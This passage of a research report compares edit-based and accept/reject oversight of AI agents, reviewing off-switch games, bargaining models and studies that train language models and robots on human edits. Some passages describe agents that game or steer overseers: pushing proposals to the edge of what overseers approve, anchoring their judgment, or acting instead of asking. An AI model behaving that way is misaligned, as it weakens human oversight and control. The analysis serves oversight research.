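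A human who makes mistakes can do more damage by replacing a proposal than by switching the robot off. Suppose the human always handles bad proposals correctly but intervenes on good ones by mistake with probability m. Mistakenly shutting the robot down loses 10, and mistakenly replacing a good proposal with one worth −10 loses 20. Waiting is then worth 6 − 6m if the human has only an off switch and 7.6 − 12m if the human can also substitute. Once m exceeds about 27%, adding the right to substitute makes the robot less willing to wait.

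*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps and lets the overseer either substitute an action or shut the agent down. At each step the agent chooses to act or ask, while the human chooses to trust or oversee. The human can intervene only if the agent asks. Overman and Bayati prove that if each substitution lowers expected future reward by at most ε compared with the agent's normal behavior, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 10. The same limit holds for shutdowns only if stopping is almost as good as carrying on, which is unlikely halfway through a useful task.

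Overman and Bayati tested the idea on a simulated grid where lava had appeared on the agent's usual route. The overseer didn't know the agent's goal and replaced its move with a random safe one. After training, the agent reached the goal without entering the lava, and the rate of safety violations fell from about 15% to zero. Even crude substitutions can therefore be enough, though they didn't run the same test with shutdowns alone. In a second experiment, language models played both the agent and the human on tasks with simulated software tools. Every risky step became safe if the agent asked and the overseer stepped in, so the results concern when to intervene, not how well an overseer can choose a replacement.

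### Which assumptions hold for AI systems

In the off-switch game, the robot's only goal is to serve the human. An AI agent with the same goal won't push its offers to the limit of what the overseer will accept, so the right to amend is useful mainly for correcting honest mistakes.

Some agents do have separate goals, because someone assigned them. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), GPT-4.1 played an agenda setter that alone could make the final offer, and it was instructed to maximize its own constituency's payoff. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) anticipates economies in which agents act for different people and organizations, with objectives that others don't know. Training might also produce the agenda setter's behavior without such instructions. If developers reward an agent for sales and let it send only approved emails, it could learn to propose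 the largest discount that overseers will approve.

Even small differences in goals can matter over a long task. Overman and Bayati show that if the agent's and the human's rewards each differ from a shared reward by at most κ per step, a switch from asking to acting that benefits the agent can reduce the human's total discounted reward by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This bound is 4 when κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99.

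The choice between open rules, closed rules and delegation depends on how far apart the two sides' goals are. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that classic delegation models, including Dessein's, assume that the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI systems. Uncertainty about the bias favors keeping the right to amend. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, the floor never loses more than 83 under an open rule, because it can always ignore the committee. Under delegation, its loss grows with the square of the disagreement and has no upper limit. Under a closed rule, the limit depends on how bad the status quo is.

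The argument that closed rules give a committee a reason to spend its own time on research also applies less to AI, because an agent's operator usually pays for the computing and can instruct the agent to investigate. The argument about honest reporting still applies if the agent has its own goals.

Voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model know what they want before they see the proposal, but an overseer may not. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies a distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over decisions. A system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal right to sign off. If reading "20%" persuades an overseer that 18% is reasonable, an overseer with the right to amend will choose 18%, even if they would have chosen 10% without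 seeing the proposal.

Amending a proposal also takes time and attention, and hospitals and software teams have measured how much. In the example on the line, suppose the overseer finds making an edit as bad as an outcome 3 units from the ideal. The overseer will then accept any offer less than 3 units away, so the proposer offers just under 3. If making an edit is worse than an outcome 4 units away, the overseer would rather reject than edit, and the proposer can again get almost 4.

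## Training language models on edits by simulated users

Writing assistants collect edits as a by-product, because people correct drafts before using them. Most of the research below replaces those people with simulated users, which are language models told what to prefer. A simulated user can edit tens of thousands of drafts cheaply. Researchers also know its exact preferences, so they can check whether an agent has learned them.

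### Three signals in one edit

Suppose the shop's agent drafts "We offer 20% off for 30 days" and the user changes it to "Take 20% off for 45 days".

The new line can serve as a target for SFT. Training then raises the probability of all six words, including the four that the user kept.

The two lines also form a preference pair for DPO. If training raises the log-probability of the new line by 2 and lowers that of the old line by 3, the gap between them widens by 5. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47.

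Finally, the edit distance measures how much the user changed the draft. Turning the old line into the new one takes one deletion ("We") and two substitutions ("offer" to "Take" and "30" to "45"), so the distance is 3, or 0.43 per word of the seven-word draft. A developer can train a second model to predict this distance for new drafts. The developer can then train the agent to write drafts that users change less, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to do better on a numerical score.

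The cost leaves out the most information, because it doesn't show which words the user objected to. In this example it also counts the new opening twice as heavily as the new duration, though the duration probably matters more to the shop. Researchers usually study the three signals separately. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues compare them in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, using a test that an earlier group built for an agent whose weights never change.

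### Describing the user's preferences in words

In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had a language model read each edit and describe the preference behind it. The agent then used these descriptions as instructions for later drafts. Gao and colleagues called the general setup PRELUDE and their method CIPHER.

In PRELUDE, an agent writes summaries or emails over 200 rounds. The documents come from several sources, and the user has a different preference for each source. For summaries of Wikipedia pages, the preference is "bullet points, parallel structure, brief", while for movie reviews it is a question-and-answer format. The agent isn't told which source a document comes from. GPT-4 plays the user, first judging whether the draft meets the preference and editing it only if it doesn't. Gao and colleagues added the judging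 step because GPT-4 otherwise edited every draft.

In each round, CIPHER does the following:

1. It finds the earlier documents most similar to the new one and merges the preference descriptions stored with them.
2. It writes a draft with the merged description in the prompt.
3. If the user changes little or nothing, it stores that description with the new document.
4. If the user changes more, it asks the language model what preference would explain the edit, and stores the answer.

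The user's edits came to about 241 tokens per summary and 156 per email when the agent did not learn from them. The best versions of CIPHER reduced these figures to 165 and 42. With an agent that knew the user's true preferences, they were 33 and 9, so CIPHER closed a little over a third of the gap on summaries and more than three quarters on emails.

Simpler ways of using the edits did worse. When the agent inferred a single preference from the first few rounds and applied it to every document, edits to summaries rose to 326 tokens, well above the level with no learning. Putting five past edits into the prompt, without describing them, reduced edits to summaries to 193 tokens but made little difference for emails.

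Fewer edits did not always mean the agent understood the user better. Among the four versions of CIPHER, the one whose emails were edited least matched the right preference 36% of the time, while the one whose emails were edited most matched it 49% of the time. Guessing would give 25%.

In PRELUDE, GPT-4 judged every draft against the listed preferences, so an unedited draft had passed a check, which is not always true in ordinary use. However, all the preferences concern style, so a summary in the right style could contain an invented fact and still pass. In a small trial, three people were instructed to enforce the same preferences. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unedited, compared with 77% of those written with the true preferences.

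Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) examined PRELUDE in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*. They gave agents different subsets of the true preferences and found a correlation of only −0.43 between the accuracy of the preferences and the edit distance. Two drafts written to the same preferences can need very different amounts of editing. They also objected that the draft influences what the user writes, and that an agent has no reason to improve a draft once it is good enough that the user won't edit it.

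In *PREDICT* (2024), Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues introduced an alternative test, PLUME, that removes editing. The agent and the simulated user each write their own text, and the agent learns by comparing the two. The researchers also developed PROSE, a method that keeps revising its description of the user's preferences until the agent's text matches the user's or the description stops changing. It then deletes any part of the description that the user's earlier texts don't support.

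On a scale where 0 is an agent with no information about the user and 100 is one that knows the user's true preferences, CIPHER scored about 40 and PROSE about 73. An agent with the user's earlier texts in its prompt scored 84, and combining those texts with PROSE raised the score to 88. A simplified version of PROSE scored 58 when it described the user's preferences from the user's text alone, and 62 when it also compared that text with the agent's own attempt. Most of the benefit in PLUME therefore came from seeing what the user wrote, and much less came from the contrast with the agent's version, which is what an edit record adds.

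### A better text or a choice between two

*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) applies coactive learning to language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Its algorithm, CoRLL, treats each draft and its improved version as a preference pair and updates the model with DPO as the pairs arrive. The paper also extends the regret bound for linear scores to other kinds of model, provided the model learns to predict the preferences well.

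They compared edits with a simpler form of feedback, a choice between two texts. For each task, they trained an expert model to act as the user. To produce an edit, they sampled five texts from the expert and returned the worst one that was still better than the learner's draft. In the other condition, the learner wrote two texts and the expert's scores determined which was better, so each choice carried at most one bit of information. They trained the learner with DPO in both conditions.

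GPT-4 preferred the summaries of the model trained on improvements to those of the original model 67% of the time, compared with 56% for the model trained on choices. On requests to a general assistant, the figures were 59% and 54%. CoRLL also tolerated bad feedback. Its win rate was still 67% in a summarization test where more than 35% of the supposed improvements were worse than the drafts by the end of training. The drafts had become better, which made them harder for the expert to improve.

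In this report's terms, the expert's improvements were counterproposals, because it wrote each text from scratch. Tucker and colleagues also tested partial edits, in which the expert rewrote only the last few tokens of a draft, and found that rewriting five was enough for the model to improve. But GPT-4's comparison didn't include the models trained that way.

Both conditions gave the learner one preference pair at a time. They differed in the quality of the preferred text, which came from the expert in one condition and from the learner in the other. A skilled human editor would provide the same advantage, but would have to do more work than someone who picks one of two drafts. The advantage also depends on how good the improvements are. In tests with a much smaller model, training on the weakest improvements worked about as well as training on choices.

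Choosing between two drafts is still not binary review, because rejecting a single draft doesn't identify a better one.

### Why partly fixed drafts limit SFT

Misra and colleagues analyze how incomplete edits affect each of the three training signals.

The first step is to define an ideal model. Its probability for each text is the original model's probability multiplied by exp(−c/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities of all texts add up to 1. Here c is the text's average edit cost and β is a positive constant. Compared with the original model, the ideal model gives more probability to texts that users change less.

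This definition doesn't account for problems that the users miss. If they never notice the 12 customers who opted out, it doesn't require the ideal model to drop them.

The main assumption is the balance equation. For any two texts A and B,

P(user changes A to B) / P(user changes B to A) = P*(B) / P*(A),

where P* is the ideal model's probability. In words, if the ideal model is three times as likely to write B as A, users must be three times as likely to change A to B as to change B to A. Misra and colleagues also assume that, whatever the draft, the user has at least a probability γ of turning it into the best text.

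For example, suppose an email can offer either 30 or 45 days, and the ideal model offers 45 days in 75% of emails. Users might change 30 to 45 in 30% of the drafts that offer 30, and 45 to 30 in 10% of the drafts that offer 45, which satisfies the equation and makes γ 0.3. If the agent offers 45 days in only 10% of its drafts, 36% of the edited emails offer 45 days: 27% that users changed from 30, and 9% that they left at 45. Editing reduces the gap from the ideal from 65 percentage points to 39.

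More generally, the contraction lemma guarantees that editing reduces the distance from the ideal to at most (1 − γ) times its original value. In the example, this bound is 45.5 points, and the actual distance is 39.

The first theorem applies the lemma to SFT. Because SFT teaches a model to reproduce the edited texts, an agent trained on unlimited data of this kind would offer 45 days in 36% of emails and never reach 75%. In general, the error has two parts. One comes from having too few examples and shrinks as the dataset grows. The other comes from partial fixes, and more edits of the same model's drafts don't remove it. Its limit depends on (1 − γ) and on how far the original model was from the ideal.

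Edits of the *new* model's drafts do help. If the shop deployed the SFT model and collected another round of edits, the next model would offer 45 days in about 52% of emails, and the one after that in 61%. Misra and colleagues prove that repeating this process with enough edits in each round brings the average error toward zero.

Under the same assumptions, DPO can reach the ideal from the first set of edits. In the example, users change 30 to 45 in 27% of all emails and 45 to 30 in 1%, so the edits favor 45 days 27 times as often. But the agent drafts 30 days nine times as often as 45, which gives users more chances to make that change. The version of DPO that the theorem covers corrects for this by comparing the model being trained with the original model. Dividing 27 by 9 gives odds of 3 to 1 in favor of 45 days, which is the ideal 75%.

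The second theorem therefore has no leftover error from partial fixes. The number of examples DPO needs depends on coverage, which is how well the texts in the data represent those a trained model might write. If no draft or edit offers 60 days, the data can't show how users would rank such an offer. The result also relies on the balance equation. Misra and colleagues leave tests with human users to later work.

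The third theorem, on learning from cost, requires that the original model already give reasonable probability to the texts the ideal model would write, and that the cost be simple enough to predict. It doesn't need the balance equation. To keep the agent from exploiting mistakes in the predictions, the method assumes the highest cost consistent with past edits. Calculating that cost is impractical for language models, so Misra and colleagues did not test this method.

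*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that partial fixes affect DPO so little in practice. In its experiments, DPO's performance depended largely on the quality of the preferred texts. When the preferred texts stayed fixed and the current model generated the rejected ones, DPO and further SFT performed almost identically.

### Strong and weak users

Misra and colleagues tested SFT and DPO on PRELUDE's two tasks, with four document sources for each. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote the drafts, and Qwen 3 32B simulated the user. A strong user edited each draft to meet every preference for its source, while a weak user edited it to meet only a few, picked at random each time. The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each type of user.

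The paper also tests two ways of combining the methods. EarlyEnsemble trains one model on the DPO and SFT losses together. LateEnsemble keeps the SFT, DPO and EarlyEnsemble models and chooses among them during use. It tries each once, then picks the model with the lowest average edit cost so far, after an adjustment that favors models it has tried less often.

Every test used 200 documents and a strong user, whichever type of user had supplied the training data. The table shows the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft. The last column gives each method's largest shortfall from the best method in any of the four settings.

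| Method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| EarlyEnsemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| LateEnsemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

The results for SFT fit the theory. On summaries, training on strong users' edits cut the cost from 0.95 to 0.54, while training on weak users' edits made almost no difference. The pattern was the same on emails but much weaker. DPO did equally well on emails with edits from either type of user, which also fits the theory.

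On summaries with strong users, the DPO-trained model had an edit cost of 1.08, higher than the untrained model's, even though its training data came from the more thorough users. Misra and colleagues report that their DPO models tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, so they cut off each output once it began repeating. A possible cause is that DPO can make both texts in a pair less probable, which leaves more probability for text unlike either. Adding the SFT loss, which makes the edited text more probable, reduced the edit cost from 1.08 to 0.21. However, the models trained with both losses also tended to repeat text, so this explanation is at best partial.

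DPO can also fail when the two texts are nearly identical, as they often are after a small edit. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) describes training on pairs of tool calls that often differed only in the value of one argument. DPO made the correct call less probable along with the wrong one. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (2023) similarly criticizes DPO for penalizing the whole rejected summary, although most of its words survive in the edit. A developer who trained on the change from 30 days to 45 could run into both problems.

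Neither way of combining the methods was best in every setting. EarlyEnsemble's summaries needed the least editing, but on weak users' edits to emails it did no better than an untrained model, while DPO alone did much better. LateEnsemble can recover from a bad choice of training method, but it uses some rounds to try the worse models. The largest shortfall was 0.159 for LateEnsemble and 0.161 for EarlyEnsemble, a negligible difference over three runs. When the researchers replaced the test user with Llama 3.3 70B, the two combinations again had the smallest shortfalls, and DPO trained on strong users' edits to summaries was again worse than no training.

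Every trained model in this experiment learned from edits. The results show which ways of using edits worked better, but they can't show whether models learn more from edits than from accept-or-reject decisions, because no model was trained only on whether users accepted or rejected the same drafts.

### Small corrections or a score for the whole text

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) studies six kinds of feedback, including ratings and corrections, but on sequences of actions rather than text. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen et al., 2026) comes closer to comparing edits with verdicts for language models.

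Qwen3-32B was trained to follow instructions about its written reasoning, such as which language to reason in. An editor, which can be a script, a language model or a mixture of both, finds the first place where the reasoning breaks the instruction and replaces as little text as possible. The average replacement is under two tokens long. The model continues from the corrected text, and the editor makes another replacement if it finds another violation. Training then raises the probability of only the replacement tokens, while a separate penalty keeps the model close to its original behavior on the text between them.

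GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, is the method in the study that comes closest to giving a verdict. The model makes several attempts at a task, and each attempt gets one score for the whole text. The score shows whether the model followed the instruction but not where it went wrong.

The table shows how often each model followed the instructions, in percent. The last column gives accuracy on a set of hard mathematics problems, as a check for damage to other skills.

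| Training | Familiar instructions | New instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| SFT on the whole corrected text | 40 | 5 | 61 |
| SFT on text from a GPT model | 92 | 63 | 43 |
| GRPO | 64 | 30 | 60 |
| Edits, collected once | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| Edits, collected throughout training | 97 | 34 | 59 |

The second and fifth rows use the same corrected texts. The main difference is that SFT trains on every word, while the edit method concentrates on the corrections. Compliance was 40% with SFT and 87% with the edit method. This suggests that, for the discount email, a developer could get much more from the change to "45" by training mainly on that token. Training on text from the GPT model also taught the instructions well, but it reduced accuracy in mathematics by 18 points, compared with at most 4 points for small corrections.

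Training on edits clearly beat GRPO on familiar instructions. On new instructions, the result depended on how the researchers collected the edits. Edits collected once gave 68%, more than double GRPO's 30%. Edits collected throughout training gave 34%, but that figure and GRPO's each varied by 9 or 10 points between runs, so the 4-point difference is weak evidence that these edits worked better.

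GRPO still differs from binary review because it compares several attempts at the same task, whereas an overseer usually sees one proposal. The editor also had an easier job than most overseers, because it had a specific instruction to enforce and searched the text for violations. The study therefore measures how much a model learns from a well-placed correction once someone has found the error.

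## Training on corrections made by people

A simulated user applies the same preferences to every draft, but people miss errors, change passages that were already fine and disagree with one another. A model might learn less from their edits than from simulated ones. Corrections also take time, so a developer has to consider whether the same people could teach the model more by giving simpler feedback.

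### Putting the weight on the changed words

*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used a model that answers questions about images and often describes things that aren't there. Annotators corrected about 1,400 of its answers, rewriting only the wrong segments. The answers averaged 64 words, with between two and three corrected segments each. Most corrections concerned objects, positions or numbers.

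Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the words in a text, so every word counts equally. Yu and colleagues gave the corrected words more weight by scoring each version as

score = (U + γC) / (u + γc).

Here U and C are the summed log-probabilities of the unchanged and corrected words, u and c are the numbers of those words, and γ is 5. Training then raises the corrected answer's score relative to the original's, as DPO does.

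If an overseer changes only "30" to "45" in a 40-word email, the new number has 2.5% of the total weight when all words count equally and 11% when changed words count five times as much (γ = 5). Since the text before the change cancels out in DPO, the extra weight mainly keeps small shifts in the probabilities of the later, unchanged words from outweighing the correction.

On a test of 146 questions, annotators found invented details of any kind in 74.7% of the original model's answers and 55.5% of the trained model's, a relative reduction of 26%. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of 34.8%, covers only invented objects.

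The corrections don't account for all of that improvement. Yu and colleagues also trained the model on an existing set of questions and answers about images. That training alone lowered the rate to 65.1%, but it didn't reduce invented objects. The extra weight on changed words added little. Ordinary DPO on the same corrections gave a rate of 57.5%, a difference of three answers out of 146.

Training on answers from a stronger model did not work as well as training on corrections. When the researchers trained the model on text that GPT-4V wrote from scratch, the rate was 75.3%, no better than before, even though GPT-4V's own rate was only 45.9%.

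Yu and colleagues also replaced the corrections with 2,200 human rankings of whole answers, and found that about 200 corrections were enough to match the result. However, they compared the number of examples, not the hours of work, and the rankings came from another project.

### Doctors' edits and imitation edits

SALT, the method in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, handles kept, added and removed words separately. A program first aligns the draft with the edited version. If a doctor changes "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin", the alignment marks "patient" and "aspirin" as kept, "takes", "one" and "daily" as removed, and "doesn't", "want", "to" and "take" as added.

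For kept and added words, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the word, so training makes these words more likely. For removed words, the loss is −log(1 − p), so training makes them less likely. If "takes" is a removed word, its loss is 1.61 when the model gives it a probability of 0.8 and 0.11 when the probability is 0.1. The developer can set a different weight for each group.

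Doctors and scribes made the edits while correcting AI-written notes of medical visits as part of their normal work, without special instructions. The training set contained 1,279 edited summaries from 70 notes by seven physicians.

The table shows how closely the trained models' summaries matched the reference summaries, on a 0-to-100 measure of shared words. The middle column gives scores on other edited notes, and the last gives scores on the dataset the researchers originally used to train the model.

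| Further training | Edited notes | Original dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | not scored | 36.1 |
| SFT on the edited summaries | 57.8 | 34.3 |
| SALT on the edits | 58.4 | 34.8 |
| SALT on the edits, SFT on some older summaries | 59.6 | 35.4 |
| SALT on the edits and on imitation edits | 60.4 | 36.3 |

The original model has no score on the edited notes because the doctors had edited its drafts to produce them, which would have given it an unfair advantage. The experiment therefore can't show how much the edits improved the model overall. But SALT beat SFT by 0.6 points, which shows that the removed words carried some additional information.

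Compared with SFT, SALT produced 5% fewer of the words that doctors had deleted. It also produced 7% fewer of the words they had added, but 7% more of the medical terms they had added.

Training on the edits alone made the model worse at its original task. With SFT, its score fell from 36.1 to 34.3. To counter this, the researchers mixed in one older example for every two edited ones. They got their best results when they turned the older examples into imitation edits, by treating a summary that a person had written independently as a correction of the model's draft. Many datasets already contain such summaries, so imitation edits need no new human work.

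Imitation edits look different from real ones. Doctors changed about 6% of the text, whereas the independent summaries differed from the drafts in 46% of it. The researchers processed the data to reduce this to 19%, but lost about a fifth of the data in doing so. A separate test used only imitation edits, on conversations the model had not seen in training. SALT raised the model's score from 36.0 to 36.6, and SFT on the same summaries raised it to 36.1. The paper doesn't compare equal numbers of real and imitation edits, so it is unclear which kind improves the model more per example.

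### Training a second model to edit

Edits can also train a model to revise other models' drafts. At NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, recruited more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries for this purpose. Three to five of them commented on each answer from a range of AI models, and other annotators then edited the answers to follow the comments. The researchers left out answers that most commenters considered perfect, which needed no editing, or useless, which needed complete rewriting. This gave them 14,461 edited answers.

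Wang and colleagues trained one model to write comments and another to edit in response to them. After SFT, the editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments identified clear problems. They suspect this happens because human editors keep most of the original words, so a model that copies the draft gets most of the words right, and SFT rewards it for that.

To correct this, they built preference pairs that ranked a good edit above no edit and above an edit that ignored the comments. Edits that ignored the comments were easy to find, because many annotators had at first changed what they personally disliked instead. Reinforcement learning on these pairs stopped the copying.

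The researchers tested the system on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Commenting and editing raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B from 62.4 to 74.8. The score of a stronger model, Nemotron 70B, rose from 85.0 to 87.0, a difference within the margin of error. A version that used more computation to generate many drafts and comments, then chose the best result, reached 92.7. When people compared this version's answers with unedited ones on 44 prompts, they preferred the edited answer 16 times and the original 7 times, and rated the rest about equal.

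The comments helped on hard requests but not on easier ones. With comments, an editing model trained only with SFT scored 86.4 on Arena Hard. Without them, it scored 84.5, slightly below the unedited drafts. On AlpacaEval, a set of easier requests, it scored 64.4 with comments and 67.4 without. Wang and colleagues didn't test edits against verdicts, but their result suggests that when an overseer edits a difficult proposal, explaining the edit gives a model useful information that the edit alone lacks.

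Supervised fine-tuning on the system's final answers can also improve the model that writes the drafts. After this training, Nemotron scored 88.4 without any editing step.

### Correcting a robot's path

People were correcting robots by hand for years before language models became common. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) applied coactive learning to two robots doing household and supermarket checkout tasks. Before the robot moved, users watched its planned path in a simulator. They could choose a better path from a ranked list or move one point on the path, either on a screen or by guiding the robot's arm.

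The update is the same as for the discount email. Suppose a robot has to carry a glass of water across a table with a laptop on it. The robot describes each path by two features, the length in meters and the share of the path that lies above the laptop. The features' current weights are −1 and 0, so the robot prefers short paths and ignores the laptop.

1. The program scores the possible paths. The straight one is 1.0 m long with 40% of it above the laptop, and scores −1.0. A detour is 1.2 m long with 10% above the laptop, and scores −1.2. The robot proposes the straight path.
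2. The user moves a point on the path, which turns it into the detour.
3. The program subtracts the features of the straight path from those of the detour. Length has gone up by 0.2 and the share above the laptop has gone down by 0.3.
4. It adds these differences to the weights, which become −0.8 and −0.3.
5. It scores the paths again. The straight path now scores −0.92 and the detour −0.99, so the robot still prefers the straight path, but only just. A second identical correction changes the weights to −0.6 and −0.6, and the detour wins by −0.78 to −0.84.

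Jain and colleagues tested the method on 35 household and 16 checkout tasks, using experts' ratings of 3,400 paths to judge the results. The method did much better than an algorithm that treated every correction as the best possible path, because that algorithm accumulated contradictory examples. It also beat a planner with hand-written rules. Users could train the robot in a few minutes. Schmittle and colleagues note that how often people re-ranked paths and how often they moved the arm varied by user and by task.

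A person can also correct a robot while it is moving. Robots had usually treated a push as a disturbance and returned to their original path once the person let go. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), the full version of work that began in 2017, instead treats a push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective. The program works out what path the push implies, compares it with the planned one, adjusts its weights and replans the rest of the task. Bajcsy and colleagues derived this method from probability theory, but as Schmittle and colleagues point out, the update closely resembles the coactive one. In user tests, learning from pushes improved the robot's performance and people's satisfaction with it.

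In the laptop example, the user wanted to protect the laptop, but the update also made the robot less averse to long paths, which could lead it to take needless detours elsewhere. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning and developed ways to reduce it, such as changing only the weight of the feature that the correction affected most. A program can also misread corrections if it interprets each push separately, because a person may need several pushes to express one wish. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) addresses this related problem.

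### Taking over the controls

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions directly into movements. When such a robot is about to fail, a person can take over the controls and finish the step. Developers then have a record of what the robot was doing and what the person did instead.

People's corrections aren't always good. *ROVE* (2026) reports that people often control humanoid robots poorly, especially just after taking over, while they are still adjusting. A robot trained to imitate those movements would learn to fumble. ROVE therefore trains another model to estimate how much progress the robot makes at each moment, so the robot can learn more from the useful parts of a takeover.

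*BEE* (2026) uses the fact that people are consistent about some aspects of a movement and not others. Someone inserting a plug might always correct its sideways position the same way but vary in how fast they push it in. The system learns to predict how a person would correct each proposed movement and how consistent people are in each direction. It then keeps the robot close to the human correction where people are consistent, and lets the robot learn by trial and error where they vary. On three real-world tasks it scored 91.2% on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods, and needed the fewest interventions. The methods differ in several ways, so this gap doesn't measure the value of the corrections alone.

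In *OopsieRecover* (2026), a person who takes over from a robot also describes the correction in words, because the movement alone can be ambiguous. Steering the robot's arm around a glass, for example, could mean "stay higher", "keep away from glass" or "slow down near the edge of the table". A model that handles both images and text then proposes possible explanations based on the scene, the robot's movement, the person's movement and the description. With only five to eight takeovers per task, the robot made 61.0% progress on real-world tasks, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. As with the comments in HelpSteer3, the reason for a correction helped the system apply it elsewhere, in this case to new objects and scenes.

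### Edits and comparisons at equal cost

If an edit takes ten times as long as a verdict, it is worth collecting only if the model learns much more from it. Few experiments compare the two using equal amounts of people's time, and most of the results above account only for the number of examples.

The most direct test is *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025), an Apple study with 21 professional designers. Each designer gave feedback on AI-generated screens in four ways, spending 10.5 minutes on each way. They chose the better of two screens, wrote comments, drew on a screenshot with an explanation of what to change, and edited the design directly. A language model carried out the changes requested in the comments and drawings.

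To check the quality of the data, researchers picked the better screen from pairs without knowing which one the designer had preferred or improved. Wu and colleagues then trained a separate version of the same model on each type of feedback, and judges compared the screens those versions produced.

| Feedback | Examples collected | Researchers agreed with designer | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
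| Choosing between two screens | 1,063 | 49% | Worst of all models tested |
| Comments | 152 | 57% | No improvement |
| Drawings with comments | 181 | 64% | Best of all models tested |
| Direct edits | 64 | 76% | Better than the original model |

Direct edits beat choices, even though designers made 17 times as many choices as edits in the same time. The choices agreed with the researchers' judgment no more often than chance, partly because the researchers had already filtered out the worst screens, leaving pairs that were hard to tell apart. Choices might do better when the options vary more in quality. The judges were six members of the research team, though they didn't know which model had produced each screen.

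Drawings did better than direct edits, probably because designers produced almost three times as many drawings as edits. This suggests a kind of correction that takes less effort, in which a person points out what is wrong and a model rewrites it.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) tested that approach on text. Annotators read two long answers to a question, highlighted the passages they liked or disliked, and gave reasons. Llama 3.1 8B, which had written the answers, then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite produced a preference pair. Highlighting and choosing the better answer took 455 seconds per pair of answers, only 9% more than the 419 seconds for choosing alone, because most of the time went into reading.

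Four people then compared answers from the resulting models. The researchers converted their judgments into Elo ratings, which predict how often one model will beat another. The untrained model was rated 1383, the model trained on choices 1465, and the model trained on rewrites 1634. The 169-point gap between the two trained models means people would prefer the one trained on rewrites about 73% of the time. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval for the gap from 4 to 247 points.

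The number of preference pairs wasn't the main reason for the difference. The rewrites supplied 1,303 pairs and the choices only 277, but the rating was still 1620 when the researchers kept only 277 of the rewrites. A more important reason may be that a rewrite aims to fix a known flaw, whereas a choice can only favor one of two flawed answers. Annotators rarely highlighted the same passages, so the model learned from many individual opinions rather than a shared standard.

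An older translation experiment found that marking errors can improve a model more per hour of human work than correcting them. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, asked ten people, most of them translation students, to correct about 1,000 machine-translated sentences and mark the wrong words in about 1,000 others. Correcting a sentence took five times as long as marking one. The researchers measured how many changes the trained model's translations needed to match a reference, as a percentage of the reference's length. Training on either kind of feedback reduced this from 58.6% to 57.4%. Training on only a fifth of the corrections, which took roughly as much effort as all the markings, reduced it to 57.9%.

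Corrections took longer partly because people changed more than they needed to. They left only 3 sentences untouched when correcting, but 273 when marking.

Kreutzer and colleagues also replaced each correction with a single number, based on the share of words the person had changed. The model trained on those numbers improved as much as the one trained on the full corrections. This weakens the case that models learn more from edits than from verdicts, since the editor's words made no measurable difference. But the number was more detailed than a yes or no, and the researchers could calculate it only because someone had already corrected the sentence. They also suspect that comparison with fixed reference translations understates what the model learned from corrections.

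These comparisons matter most to a developer who pays people specifically to give feedback. The doctors whose edits trained SALT had to correct their notes anyway, so their edits took no extra time. Ranking alternative summaries would have been additional work.

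## Experiments on forecasts that people may adjust

The right to edit also affects whether people use a model's output. Psychologists have tested this with numerical forecasts, because a person can change a forecast by any amount and researchers can measure the resulting error exactly. In the main experiments, researchers randomly assign which participants may adjust a model's forecasts and which must accept them unchanged. None of the experiments trains the model on the adjustments, so they concern the accuracy of the final forecast and not what a model could learn.

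The work began with algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lose confidence in a statistical model faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Many then choose the human even when they have watched the model do better. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out that other researchers often cite this paper as evidence of how much people use algorithms in general, although it concerns the effect of seeing one err. Most participants who knew nothing about the model's record chose it.

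### A small amount of control

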